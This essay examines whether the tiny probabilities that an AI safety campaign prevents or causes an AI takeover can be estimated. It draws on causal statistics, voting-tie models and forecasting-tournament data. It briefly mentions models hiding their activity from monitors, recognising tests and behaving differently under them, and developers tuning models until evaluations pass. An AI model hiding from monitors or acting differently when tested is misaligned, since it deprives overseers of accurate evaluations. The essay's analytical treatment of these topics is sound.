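# Forecasting very unlikely counterfactual impacts of AI safety advocacy

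## What the question asks

AI safety advocacy means persuading AI companies, governments and the public to guard against the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Some advocates worry most about an AI takeover, in which AI systems irreversibly gain control of the world against human wishes. A takeover would affect everyone, so even a tiny change in its probability could outweigh everything else a campaign achieves. But a campaign could raise or lower that probability, and one person's campaign will almost certainly not affect whether a takeover happens. An advocate who calls a campaign good because of its effect on takeover therefore has to judge whether it is more likely to prevent a takeover or to cause one, when both are very unlikely. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can make that comparison reliably.

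### Campaigning for an evaluation

Suppose someone is deciding whether to spend a year campaigning for every large AI developer to run a new evaluation before releasing a model. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do, which helps people judge whether it is dangerous. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evaluators test models for particularly dangerous knowledge or skills, such as the ability to help with cyberattacks, and companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making highly consequential decisions about releasing models. The new evaluation would measure how well a model can hide its activity from the people who monitor it.

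The campaign could prevent a takeover if a company adopts the test, finds that its newest model is alarmingly good at hiding, and cancels the release. Without the campaign, the company would have released the model, which would have gone on to seize control. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers already use evaluation results when they decide whether to add safeguards, restrict access or delay deployment. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* argues for a reliable early-warning system for takeover because measures strong enough to stop one would be costly and would meet fierce opposition unless people knew that the danger was real. The hardest condition to meet is that the release would have gone ahead without the campaign. This campaign prevented nothing if another test would have caught the same model, or if another campaigner would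 have won the same test in time.

The same test could also help cause a takeover. A developer who wants a more capable model might train it on tasks similar to those that measure hiding, and it might then learn to hide sooner than it otherwise would. The developer might also trust a passing result too much. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock and Casper, 2026) notes that outside evaluators often have limited access to a model, limited information and little time. It argues that wider access would reduce false negatives, in which a test misses a real danger. Models are also increasingly likely to recognise a test and behave differently during it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

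*nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises a related worry about the document Anthropic published with its Claude 4 models. Anthropic ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to steer it. nostalgebraist infers that the company would stop once enough of the tests came out well. The released model would then be certain to pass most of them, which makes its passing less reassuring.

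These are reasons to think that a test can mislead, but the harmful route also requires that the developer would have been more careful without the test. If the developer would have released the model untested, a weak test does not make a takeover more likely.

### Two small probabilities and their difference

The counterfactual impact of an action is the difference between what happens if someone takes the action and what would have happened without it. For the campaign there are four possibilities. A takeover happens with or without it; no takeover happens with or without it; a takeover would happen without the campaign and does not happen with it; or no takeover would happen without the campaign and one does happen with it. Call the probability of the prevented takeover *p*, the prevention probability, and the probability of the caused takeover *c*, the causation probability. If *b* is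 the probability of a takeover that happens either way, then:

- takeover probability without the campaign = *b* + *p*
- takeover probability with the campaign = *b* + *c*
- fall in takeover probability due to the campaign = *p* − *c*

The campaign's effect is *p* − *c*, which can be positive or negative. The large background risk *b* cancels out, so two people who disagree widely about how likely a takeover is could still agree about the campaign's effect.

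Both numbers depend on what "without the campaign" means. The campaigner would do something else with the year, and other people would react. DiGiovanni points out that work on one measure can draw people away from another. If the other measure was slightly better, the work does harm on balance even though its direct effects are good.

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the campaign had no effects except on takeover, its expected value would be (*p* − *c*) multiplied by the value of avoiding a takeover. With invented figures of three in a billion for *p* and one in a billion for *c*, the campaign would lower the risk by two in a billion. If eight billion lives were at stake, it would save sixteen lives in expectation, which is a very good result for a year's work. If the two figures were swapped, the campaign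 would instead cause sixteen deaths in expectation.

Medical statisticians use the same arithmetic for treatments. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, write the average effect of a treatment as the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, where "benefit" means that the patient recovers with the treatment and would not have recovered without it. The difference is easier to estimate than either probability. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, take a case in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by 28 percentage points. The probability of benefit could be anywhere from 28% to 49%, and the probability of harm anywhere from zero to 21%, because no doctor can both treat and not treat the same patient. Dawid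 and Senn do not consider this a problem for the decision, because a doctor who relies on the difference alone will get the most recoveries. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) gives an equivalent rule for a patient who might take a strong antibiotic, under which the patient switches to the treatment if the probability of benefit is at least as high as the probability of harm.

The doctor can get both recovery rates from a trial and subtract one from the other, without estimating benefit and harm separately. The advocate has no such trial, because nobody can compare a group of worlds with the campaign to a group without it. The advocate therefore has to work out *p* − *c* by reasoning about how each outcome could come about, which means estimating the two small probabilities separately.

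The difference *p* − *c* may not be enough to guide someone who thinks that causing a disaster is worse than failing to prevent one. Watson and Beckers discuss a rule under which a doctor treats only if the probability of benefit exceeds (1 + λ) times the probability of harm, where λ measures aversion to causing harm. If λ is 2, an advocate following this rule would need *p* to be more than three times *c*, and knowing *p* − *c* might not settle whether it is. If λ is zero, the rule depends only on the sign of *p* − *c*, as ordinary expected value does.

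The other qualification is that some randomness may remain even after every cause is fixed, as in the models that Watson and Beckers study. A takeover might then happen in one history and not in the other for reasons unconnected with the campaign. Suppose that the risk is 10% either way and that the two histories are independent draws. Then *p* is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, and so is *c*, although the campaign does nothing. People who call these events very rare assume instead that everything the campaign doesn't influence turns out the same in both histories, which makes *p* and *c* both tiny. The difference between *p* and *c* is the same under either assumption, which is a good reason to treat it as the quantity of interest.

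### DiGiovanni's claim

Forecasters usually judge probabilities by their calibration, the match between the stated probabilities and how often such events happen. Someone who gives a 10% chance to each of 200 events is well calibrated at that level if about 20 of them happen. Precision is a separate property that concerns how finely a person states a probability and whether the detail carries information. A forecast of 12.4% is more precise than one of "about 10%", but the extra digits are useful only if rounding them away would make the forecasts worse.

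Neither property is easy to check for *p* and *c*. If the probability is one in a billion, even a perfect forecaster would have to make billions of forecasts before a handful of the events occurred. Also, if the campaign goes ahead and no takeover follows, nobody can observe whether one would have followed without the campaign, and this would be true even if the events were common. Dawid and Senn make the same point about a single patient, noting that even after seeing the outcome, the doctor can't observe whether the treatment helped or harmed that patient.

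In 2025, Anthony DiGiovanni made the claim at issue. He is Research Lead at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a charity, where he studies how advanced AI systems might miss opportunities to cooperate. He has a master's degree in statistics from the University of Michigan, according to the charity's *Team* page. He states on his forum profile that his opinions are his own.

The claim appears in a footnote to the second of four essays on what he calls unawareness, which means not having thought of some possible consequences of an action, or having thought of them only in outline. In the passage above the footnote, he answers an objection based on superforecasters, people with top records in tournaments of short-range forecasting questions. They make numerical forecasts about complicated matters, such as the length of a war, and do clearly better than chance. Critics infer that careful people can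 also make numerical estimates of the consequences of their own actions without listing every causal path.

DiGiovanni replies in the footnote that an expected value depends on many factors, so mild imprecision about each can add up to high imprecision about the whole. He also distinguishes forecasts of an event's unconditional likelihood, such as "misaligned ASI takes over", from comparisons of the likelihoods of "very rare counterfactual impacts", such as "advocating for this eval prevents a misaligned ASI takeover" and "advocating for this eval causes a misaligned ASI takeover". (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and it is misaligned if it pursues goals that its makers did not intend.) He writes that he knows of no evidence that people can predict "events this unlikely" with "a high degree of precision". For the case that they can't, he refers readers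 to a 2010 article by Paul Goodwin and George Wright on the limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events.

This is a modest claim. DiGiovanni says he knows of no evidence, which leaves open that some exists, and he does not assert that *p* equals *c* or that the campaign would do harm. He also cannot mean that small probabilities are always impossible to estimate, because in the same essay he accepts that a person can be sure enough that a sandwich will not kill them. His reason is that people understand the mechanisms involved and have a long record of success with problems of that kind. So the difficulty arises when an event is rare, its mechanism is poorly understood, and there is no comparable record. Evidence can help show how far the last two conditions apply to the campaign.

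The footnote supports a much larger argument, which DiGiovanni restated in *Cluelessness* (2026). Its first premise is that to prefer one action to another on impartial altruistic grounds, which give weight to everyone affected however distant, a person needs some reason to expect that an ideal reasoner would find its total consequences better. The second is that a person whose grasp of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason in either direction. The third is that everyone's grasp of the consequences of every action is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruism justifies no preference between any two actions. *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), the third essay of the original sequence, develops this argument using expected values that are ranges instead of single numbers.

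Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, reported on a competition for critiques of the argument, which attracted 76 essays. The three judges saw promise in the winning entries but did not significantly change their minds, and they withheld the top prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the judges, so the outcome is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

Someone can reject the larger argument, which concerns all consequences across the universe, including whether a future without a takeover would be better in total than one with it, and still face the problem in the footnote. The footnote concerns one event that might happen within a few years. A person who cares only about people now alive, and has no doubt that a takeover would be terrible for them, still has to judge whether *p* is larger than *c*.

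### Size, sign and choice

Much of the disagreement is easier to follow if one separates three questions: whether anyone can know how large the campaign's effect is, whether anyone can know if it is positive or negative, and what an advocate should do if nobody can know either.

An advocate needs to know the size of the effect to compare the campaign with other uses of the same year, such as technical research or a campaign for a different law. Size is the hardest thing to know because it requires a usable estimate of *p* − *c*, and when *p* and *c* are close, small errors in each can be larger than the difference between them.

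Knowing the sign requires less precise estimates than knowing the size, especially when the two probabilities are far apart. If *p* is a hundred times *c*, an advocate can be wrong about each by a factor of five and still rank them correctly. If *p* is only a tenth larger than *c*, errors of 5% in each can reverse the ranking. DiGiovanni's footnote, read literally, is about precision, so it counts directly against knowing the size. It bears on the sign only if *p* and *c* are close or the estimates of them are very poor. He also thinks that we can't know the sign, but he bases that on the wider argument about unawareness.

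An advocate who knows neither must still decide how to spend the year. Not campaigning also affects the risk of takeover, in ways that are at least as hard to foresee. Not knowing the sign of the campaign's effect on takeover is different from knowing that *p* and *c* are equal, which would let the advocate ignore that effect. Some of DiGiovanni's critics think the advocate should act on a best guess, however uncertain. DiGiovanni holds that impartial altruism gives no guidance in this situation, although other values, such as honesty and compassion, still can. An advocate might also have reasons to campaign that don't depend on takeover, for instance that the same test would expose models that deceive their users.

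## How small the probabilities are and how exactly they must be known

Nobody can count how often campaigns like this one have prevented or caused an AI takeover, so *p* and *c* have to be estimated indirectly. An advocate can multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to the outcome, or divide the combined effect of everyone who works on AI safety by the number of people. An advocate can also borrow the statistical methods that political scientists use to estimate the chance that a single vote will decide an election.

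### Multiplying a chain of steps

A forecast posted on an online forum shows how multiplication works. It concerned warning shots, incidents in which an AI system does something alarming enough to change people's minds before any catastrophe. The forecaster assumed that AI would lead to catastrophe if there were no warning shots, and estimated the chance that one or more of them would tip the outcome from catastrophe to a good future:

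- at least one warning shot happens: 75%
- people working on AI safety have a good plan for responding: 50%
- they have enough influence to put the plan into effect: 35%
- the plan tips the outcome: 5%

The product is 0.66%. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A community with a good plan is probably also well organised and well connected, so it is more likely to have influence than one without. Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of a good plan and of influence would therefore give too low an answer.

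The forecaster described the numbers as quick and very rough, and the last as a gut-level guess. Most of the uncertainty is in that last step. The true value can be at most a third higher than the 75% estimate, because no probability exceeds 100%, but the 5% estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Errors also compound when the steps are multiplied. If each of four steps might be wrong by a factor of two, their product could be wrong by a factor of 16 if all the errors went the same way, and would typically be wrong by a factor of about four if they were independent. With ten such steps, the product could be wrong by a factor of about 1,000 at worst and would typically be wrong by a factor of about nine.

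Opinions about individual steps also change. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that developers now retrain and replace their models often, so a model that expects its values to be changed might make a clumsy bid for power before it could succeed. That is a reason to raise the 75%. The essay also calls preparation for warning shots neglected, which is a reason to lower the 50%.

The 0.66% describes what a whole community might achieve if catastrophe were otherwise certain. Estimating one campaigner's *p* would require multiplying that figure by the chance that catastrophe is the default and the chance that this campaigner contributes something nobody else would have. If those chances were 20% and one in 10,000, both invented, *p* would be about 1.3 in 10 million. The causation probability requires a separate calculation with different steps. For instance, a scare might lead a government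 to take over AI development and build a dangerous system itself.

### Dividing a group's effect among its members

In a 2023 online discussion, an AI alignment researcher put the chance of a takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15% as things stood, and at about 50% if nobody tried to avoid one. On those figures, everyone's efforts together lower the risk by 35 percentage points. If 100,000 people shared the credit equally, each would have lowered it by 3.5 in a million.

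The researcher doubted that "no effort" is a fully coherent alternative. Companies would try to stop their products from misbehaving because they want good products, and it is hard to separate that from safety work, or voluntary measures from regulation. It also matters how long the neglect lasts. The researcher thought the eventual risk might be 80% to 90% if nobody ever made an effort, which would roughly double the total. It is equally unclear how many people to divide the total by, since an engineer who fixes a fault in a commercial product may deserve a share. The researcher also said that such estimates might come out at 33% one day and 66% another, a swing nearly as large as the whole effect.

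Even a correct estimate of the total effect would give only the average share per person. An advocate needs the marginal effect, which is how much one more person would add. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calculates both as reductions in the probability of an existential catastrophe, measured in millionths. If 350 people have lowered the probability by 10 percentage points, the average share is 286 millionths. But if expanding the workforce from 350 to 10,000 people would lower it by 10 points, and each new person contributed equally, one more person's career would lower it by only 10 millionths.

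In the essay's third model, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the workforce, so each new person adds less than the one before. One more career lowers the risk by 49 millionths, while the first 350 people lower it by about 10 percentage points, or about 290 millionths each. That average is almost six times the effect of one more career, and the gap widens as the field grows. People also contribute unequally. If a tenth of them account for nine-tenths of the impact, as in one of the essay's models, the median professional contributes 31 millionths, about a ninth of the average.

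The essay calls its models extremely naive, and they all assume that more safety work lowers the risk. This is a serious limitation here. A group's total effect is already the good minus the harm, so dividing it gives a share of *p* − *c* whose sign is fixed in advance. Yet a movement can do good overall while its next campaign does harm, for instance by drawing evaluators away from a better test.

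### The chance of casting a decisive vote

Researchers have used data to estimate the very small probability of one kind of counterfactual impact, a single vote deciding an election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) did this for the 2008 US presidential election, using forecasts based on state polls a week beforehand. A vote is decisive if the voter's state is necessary for a national win and the vote in that state is tied. They multiplied the probability that the state is necessary by the probability of a tie there if it is. The result was about one in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and one in 60 million for the average American voter.

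Statisticians can estimate the chance of an exact tie even though no presidential election has come down to one vote. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998) show how in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*. A forecast assigns probabilities to the possible vote shares. In a state with *n* voters, the chance of an exact tie is roughly the height of the forecast's probability curve at 50%, divided by *n*. To draw the curve, a statistician needs to know how often such forecasts miss by one point, two points or five, which can be learned from ordinary elections.

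A worked example shows the method's advantage over pure theory. The table gives the chance of a tie in a state with three million voters. In the first two rows, the forecast error follows a bell curve; in the last two, each voter decides independently of the others.

| Assumption | Chance of an exact tie |
|---|---|
| Forecast share of 51%, typical error of 2 points | 1 in 170,000 |
| Forecast share of 51%, typical error of 10 points | 1 in 760,000 |
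| Each voter has a 50% chance of choosing the candidate | 1 in 2,200 |
| Each voter has a 51% chance of choosing the candidate | 1 in 10²⁶⁴ |

A fivefold change in the forecast error changes the estimated probability by a factor of about four. In the model of independent voters, a change of one percentage point changes it enormously. That model is wrong because a recession or a scandal moves many voters at once. Gelman, King and Boscardin report that models without data, usually ones that assume independence, have led to similar mistakes about space shuttle safety and DNA matching.

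Real ties provide a further check. Mulligan and Hunter examined 16,577 elections to the US Congress and 40,036 to state legislatures, and found that very close results are rarer than a model of independent voters predicts. In the published version, *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* (2003), one in 89,000 votes cast in congressional elections and one in 15,000 cast in state legislative elections went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. Lucas (2026) cites a database that lists 1,371 tied elections in the United States since 1992 and another 530 decided by one vote.

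The estimates become less reliable as a tie becomes less likely. An analyst who posts as pakremp repeated the 2008 calculation for the 2016 presidential election, and got chances from one in a million in New Hampshire to one in 30 billion in Oklahoma. The calculation used a curve on which large forecasting errors are more common than on the usual bell curve. The choice of curve hardly matters where an error of typical size would produce a tie. But where a tie would need an error six times as large, this curve gives a chance about 200,000 times higher than the bell curve does. Few elections have produced errors that large, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right.

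The philosopher Toby Ord derives a lower limit on the chance of a tie from the mild assumption that the curve of possible vote shares has a single peak. The peak is then on the favourite's side, and the curve falls steadily from the 50% mark across all the results in which the underdog wins. Its height at 50% must therefore be at least its average height over those results. This makes the chance of a tie at least twice the underdog's chance of winning, divided by the number of voters, *n*. In an even race, that is one in *n*. Gelman (2024) welcomed the proof in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, but pointed out in the discussion below it that one in *n* is not a minimum in a state like California, where a tie is far less likely than one in 20 million.

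So people can sometimes estimate probabilities of one in 10 million quite well, but voting has features that the campaign lacks. The rule that turns votes into a winner is public and exact. Thousands of elections show how the margin varies, and a tie is one value of that margin. Also, a vote for a candidate can't make that candidate lose, so a voter has no *c* to estimate when working out their effect on who wins. For the advocate, the closest equivalent to a margin might be how close a company came to cancelling a release, and there is no record of thousands of such decisions, let alone of how close each one came to a takeover.

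### When errors hide the sign

Suppose that rough calculations lead the advocate to put *p* between 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million) and 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and *c* between 5 × 10⁻⁹ and 5 × 10⁻⁷. The difference *p* − *c* then ranges from about −4.9 × 10⁻⁷, with the lowest *p* and the highest *c*, to about +10⁻⁶, with the highest *p* and the lowest *c*. With eight billion lives at stake, the campaign's expected effect could be anywhere from about 3,900 lives lost to about 8,000 saved.

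The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale is 10⁻⁷ for *p* and 5 × 10⁻⁸ for *c*, so the best guess is that prevention is twice as likely as causation. Each guess could be wrong by a factor of ten either way. If the errors are independent, one guess might be ten times too high while the other is ten times too low, which would make the ratio wrong by a factor of 100. In general, if the advocate knows each probability only within a factor of *k* either way, the best-guess ratio has to exceed *k*² to determine the sign. A ratio of two is enough only if *k* is below about 1.4.

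This standard is demanding because the sign must stay the same under the worst combination of errors. An advocate can conclude more by assigning probabilities to the values in each range. Suppose that each true value follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a 95% chance of lying in its range. The chance that *p* exceeds *c* is then about 66%. The average value of *p* is also twice that of *c*, so the expected effect of the campaign is positive.

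That conclusion can reverse if the advocate understands the harmful routes less well than the helpful ones. Suppose the advocate can give *c* only within a factor of 30 instead of ten. The best guess for *c* stays at 5 × 10⁻⁸, and *p* is still more likely than not to be larger. But the wider range includes some much higher values of *c*, which raise its average to about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷, above the average for *p* of about 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. The expected effect is now negative, although the advocate has learned nothing bad about the campaign. An expected-value calculation therefore depends on the widths of the ranges as well as their centres, and people usually have even less evidence about the widths.

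### Separating direction from rarity

A good reply to all this is that the errors in *p* and *c* are probably not independent. Both probabilities are tiny largely because they require the same things to happen. A company has to adopt the test, a model capable of takeover has to be close to release, and the company's decision has to depend on the result. Someone who overestimates the chance of any of these will overestimate both probabilities by the same factor, so their ratio won't change.

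One can write this down by splitting the problem in two. Let *a* be the chance that the campaign is decisive at all, meaning that a takeover happens either with it or without it but not both. Let *q* be the chance that, if the campaign is decisive, it is decisive for the better. Then:

- *p* = *a* × *q*
- *c* = *a* × (1 − *q*)
- *p* − *c* = *a* × (2*q* − 1)

Since *a* is positive, the sign depends only on whether *q* is above one half. In the example, *a* is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ and *q* is two thirds. If *a* were a thousand times smaller, the campaign would still do more good than harm in expectation. The advocate can therefore know the sign without measuring the probability of a one-in-a-million event. They only need to estimate an everyday probability, such as whether a new safety test is more likely to make a company careful or careless if it changes the company's behaviour at all.

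I would put more weight on this reply than on the factor-*k* rule, at least as an answer to the argument from rarity.

Assuming independent errors, as in the earlier example, amounts to knowing almost nothing about *q*. If the ratio could be anywhere from 1:50 to 200:1, *q* could be anywhere from 2% to 99.5%. Few people who have thought about a particular test would be that uncertain about its direction. Some of the errors are independent, though. The danger that developers will train models on tasks resembling the test has no counterpart among the helpful routes, so an error in estimating it changes only *c*.

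The reply also assumes that everything the campaign doesn't influence turns out the same in both histories. If the histories are instead independent draws, each with a background risk of 10%, *a* is about 18% and *q* is almost exactly one half. An expected benefit of 5 × 10⁻⁸ would then require *q* to exceed one half by about one seven-millionth, a difference no one could judge directly. Under this convention, the advocate does better to ask how the campaign shifts the overall risk.

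DiGiovanni's wider argument implies that *q* has no determinate value. That objection would apply equally to common events, and an event's rarity alone does not prevent us from determining the sign.

Rarity does matter for the size of the effect, and so for whether the campaign is worth its cost. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses a figure of roughly $5,000 to save a life through the best charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. If the campaign costs $80,000, the same money could save 16 lives. To save as many lives in expectation by lowering the risk to eight billion people, the campaign needs a *p* − *c* of at least two in a billion. If *q* is two thirds, *a* has to be at least six in a billion. If *q* is only 51%, *a* has to be at least one in 10 million. An advocate who is confident of the direction but can't tell whether *a* is one in a million or one in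 a billion doesn't know whether to campaign or donate the money.

Gelman makes the same point about voting. A decision-maker multiplies the chance of a decisive vote by a very large number, so the difference between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ can change the decision. Gelman is disagreeing with the psychologist Paul Meehl, who had argued that the exact chance doesn't matter once it is below one in 10,000.

### Why nobody can score such forecasts

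Showing with 95% confidence that an event's rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials in which it never occurs. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no events in *n* independent trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, or about e⁻ʳⁿ, which falls to 5% when *r* × *n* is about 3. Seeing no events therefore rules out rates above roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Campaigns can't provide three million independent trials, partly because all the campaigns in one world face the same possible takeover.

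Showing that *p* is larger than *c* would take even more campaigns. If *q* is two thirds, an observer would need about 70 decisive campaigns to have an 80% chance of showing that the good ones outnumber the bad. If *a* is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, finding that many would take nearly half a billion campaigns. The observer would also have to know what would have happened without each campaign.

Scoring rules, which grade a forecast by how far it was from the outcome, barely penalize errors at this scale. The quadratic score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who says 10⁻⁴ when the true probability is 10⁻⁶ is wrong by a factor of 100, but the error adds only about 10⁻⁸ to their average score. Giving a fair coin a 50.01% chance of landing heads adds the same amount.

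Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster's penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. This score is more sensitive to small probabilities, but the same hundredfold error, saying 10⁻⁴ when the truth is 10⁻⁶, still adds only about 9 × 10⁻⁵ to the average penalty per forecast. The opposite error, saying 10⁻⁶ when the truth is 10⁻⁴, adds about four times as much, and the increase comes from the rare occasions when the event happens. Until the event happens, a forecaster who underestimates its probability scores better than one who gives the true probability. Forecasting tournaments mostly avoid these problems by asking about fairly common events.

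A randomised trial would not solve the problem either, even if an experimenter could run many copies of the world and choose at random which ones had the campaign. The background risk cancels out of *p* − *c* but would still add noise to the comparison. With a background risk of 10% and a true effect of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the experimenter would need more than 500 trillion worlds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

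Even then, as with Dawid and Senn's patients, the trial would not reveal *p* and *c* separately. A difference of 5 × 10⁻⁸ could mean that the campaign is decisive five times in 100 million, always for the better, or that it is decisive five times in a million, but for the better only 50.5% of the time. Under the harm-averse rule that Watson and Beckers discuss, with λ = 2, the advocate would go ahead only in the first case.

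## Forecasting tournaments and the value of exact numbers

Forecasting tournaments cover events common enough to score, so their results can show whether the exact numbers in a forecast carry information. Many foreign policy analysts doubt that they do. They think world politics is too complicated for anyone to tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, and that a number makes a hunch look more rigorous than it is. But vague words can mislead too. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that a group of Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean the odds were favourable.

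### Rounding forecasts and scoring them again

Friedman, Baker and colleagues tell that story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) and then test the doubt. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The agency asked, for example, who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The data cover 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions. The project randomly assigned some people to work in teams and gave some an hour's training in forecasting. Each year it named the top 2% of performers superforecasters.

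The researchers first scored the original forecasts with the Brier score, another name for the quadratic score. Lower scores are better: someone who gives an event a 60% chance scores 0.16 if it happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The researchers then divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins, moved every forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and scored the forecasts again. With three bins, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. They measured the loss from rounding as the percentage increase in the score, so if a group's score on a question rises from 0.16 to 0.20, the loss is 25%.

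The numbers of bins match the ways intelligence analysts express uncertainty. Phrases such as "we judge that" amount to two bins, because they convey only that something is probably true. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and official scales from "remote" to "almost certain" have seven. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, with the median across questions in brackets.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
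|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% (1.2%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% (0.2%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% (2.4%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% (10.2%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding the forecasts made every group less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy, so the exact numbers were not just noise. If they had been, rounding would not have reduced accuracy. It might even have improved it, since people tend to be overconfident and rounding pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle.

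The superforecasters' percentages are so large partly because their original errors were so small. Someone who gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0004. Rounding to two bins changes the forecast to 25% and raises the score to 0.0625. That is about 156 times as high, although 25% would still have been a reasonable forecast. The medians are therefore a better guide.

The effective sample is also much smaller than 888,328, because each question drew more than 2,000 forecasts on average and all of them depended on the same outcome. Friedman and colleagues therefore treated each of the 380 questions as a single case. That is enough to detect the losses in the table, but far too few to test very small probabilities. Even if all 380 questions had been about independent one-in-a-million events and none had happened, the data would have ruled out only rates above about 0.8%.

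### How fine the distinctions are

The researchers measured each person's precision by rounding their forecasts into more and more bins until the typical loss of accuracy was no longer statistically detectable. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bins, each about nine percentage points wide. An otherwise average forecaster with no training and no team could use only about three. Training and teamwork each raised the number a little, while education and numeracy made no detectable difference after controlling for accuracy.

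Nine points is a cautious figure because small losses are harder to detect in forecasters who answered few questions, and some of them may have been more precise than their records could show. But the study does not establish that anyone can reliably tell 62% from 63%. Most participants didn't try to, and about three-quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five.

An advocate who multiplies a chain of probabilities needs small relative errors, but a nine-point band allows much larger relative errors when the probabilities are low. A band centered on 50% runs from 45.5% to 54.5%, so the estimate is within a tenth of the true value. A band centered on 5% runs from 0.5% to 9.5%, so the true value could be ten times lower than the estimate or almost twice as high.

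Superforecasters seem to make finer distinctions near the ends of the scale. When the researchers moved the superforecasters' forecasts between 0 and 14% to the middle of that range, accuracy fell by 85.8% on average and 32.2% at the median, so superforecasters evidently could tell a 2% chance from a 12% chance. The official US scale of 2015 has seven bins, but the two outermost are only about five points wide. Under that scale, superforecasters lost 6.1% of their accuracy on average, compared with 40.4% under seven equal bins.

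Most participants did not have this skill. Across all participants, rounding forecasts between 0 and 14% worsened the average Brier score by 3.4% but slightly improved the median. Rounding improved both the average and the median under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A typical participant who forecast 2% would have scored about as well, or better, by forecasting 7%.

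The data provide almost no information about probabilities below 1%. Nineteen per cent of the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100%, and a forecaster who entered 0 might have meant one in a thousand or one in a billion. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0 when the event happens, so the researchers changed every 0 to 1% before applying it. If the prevention probability *p* is around one in 10 million, it is 100,000 times smaller than the smallest probability in that test.

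Friedman and colleagues have good evidence against the view that numbers are meaningless in complicated political matters, but DiGiovanni's claim is about much smaller probabilities. The forecasters in Friedman's study looked only 76 days ahead on average. Exact numbers remained useful at the longer horizons in the data, but no question took many years to resolve.

### AI forecasters catch up

Since those tournaments, AI systems have become about as good as the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions whose answers aren't yet known. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead.

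By July 2026 the gap had closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The institute tested whether the system's accuracy differed from the superforecasters' and got a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. The figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 14% and 16%. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute says its results fit parity better than AI superiority.

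Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected the same month in *Not So Fast*. It pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their answers. The AI systems have kept improving and answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for how hard the questions were. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the institute concedes that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

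The company's other objection is that a model could get a respectable score by copying market prices. Half of the questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and forecasters see the market's price, which is itself a probability. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that submitting the market price unchanged would earn about 70.9 on ForecastBench's index, where always answering 50% earns 50. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries with enough resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given. None did significantly better after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast both did significantly better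 than the price. Others had singled out those two before the analysis, so Dominus thinks the uncorrected results deserve some weight.

The simple models that the institute runs for reference scored only 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. The gap shows how much of a good score can come from other people's forecasts, though it doesn't show that the leading systems are copying, because the simple models lack their research tools. No market prices the causation probability of an advocacy campaign, so a forecaster would have to estimate it without that help.

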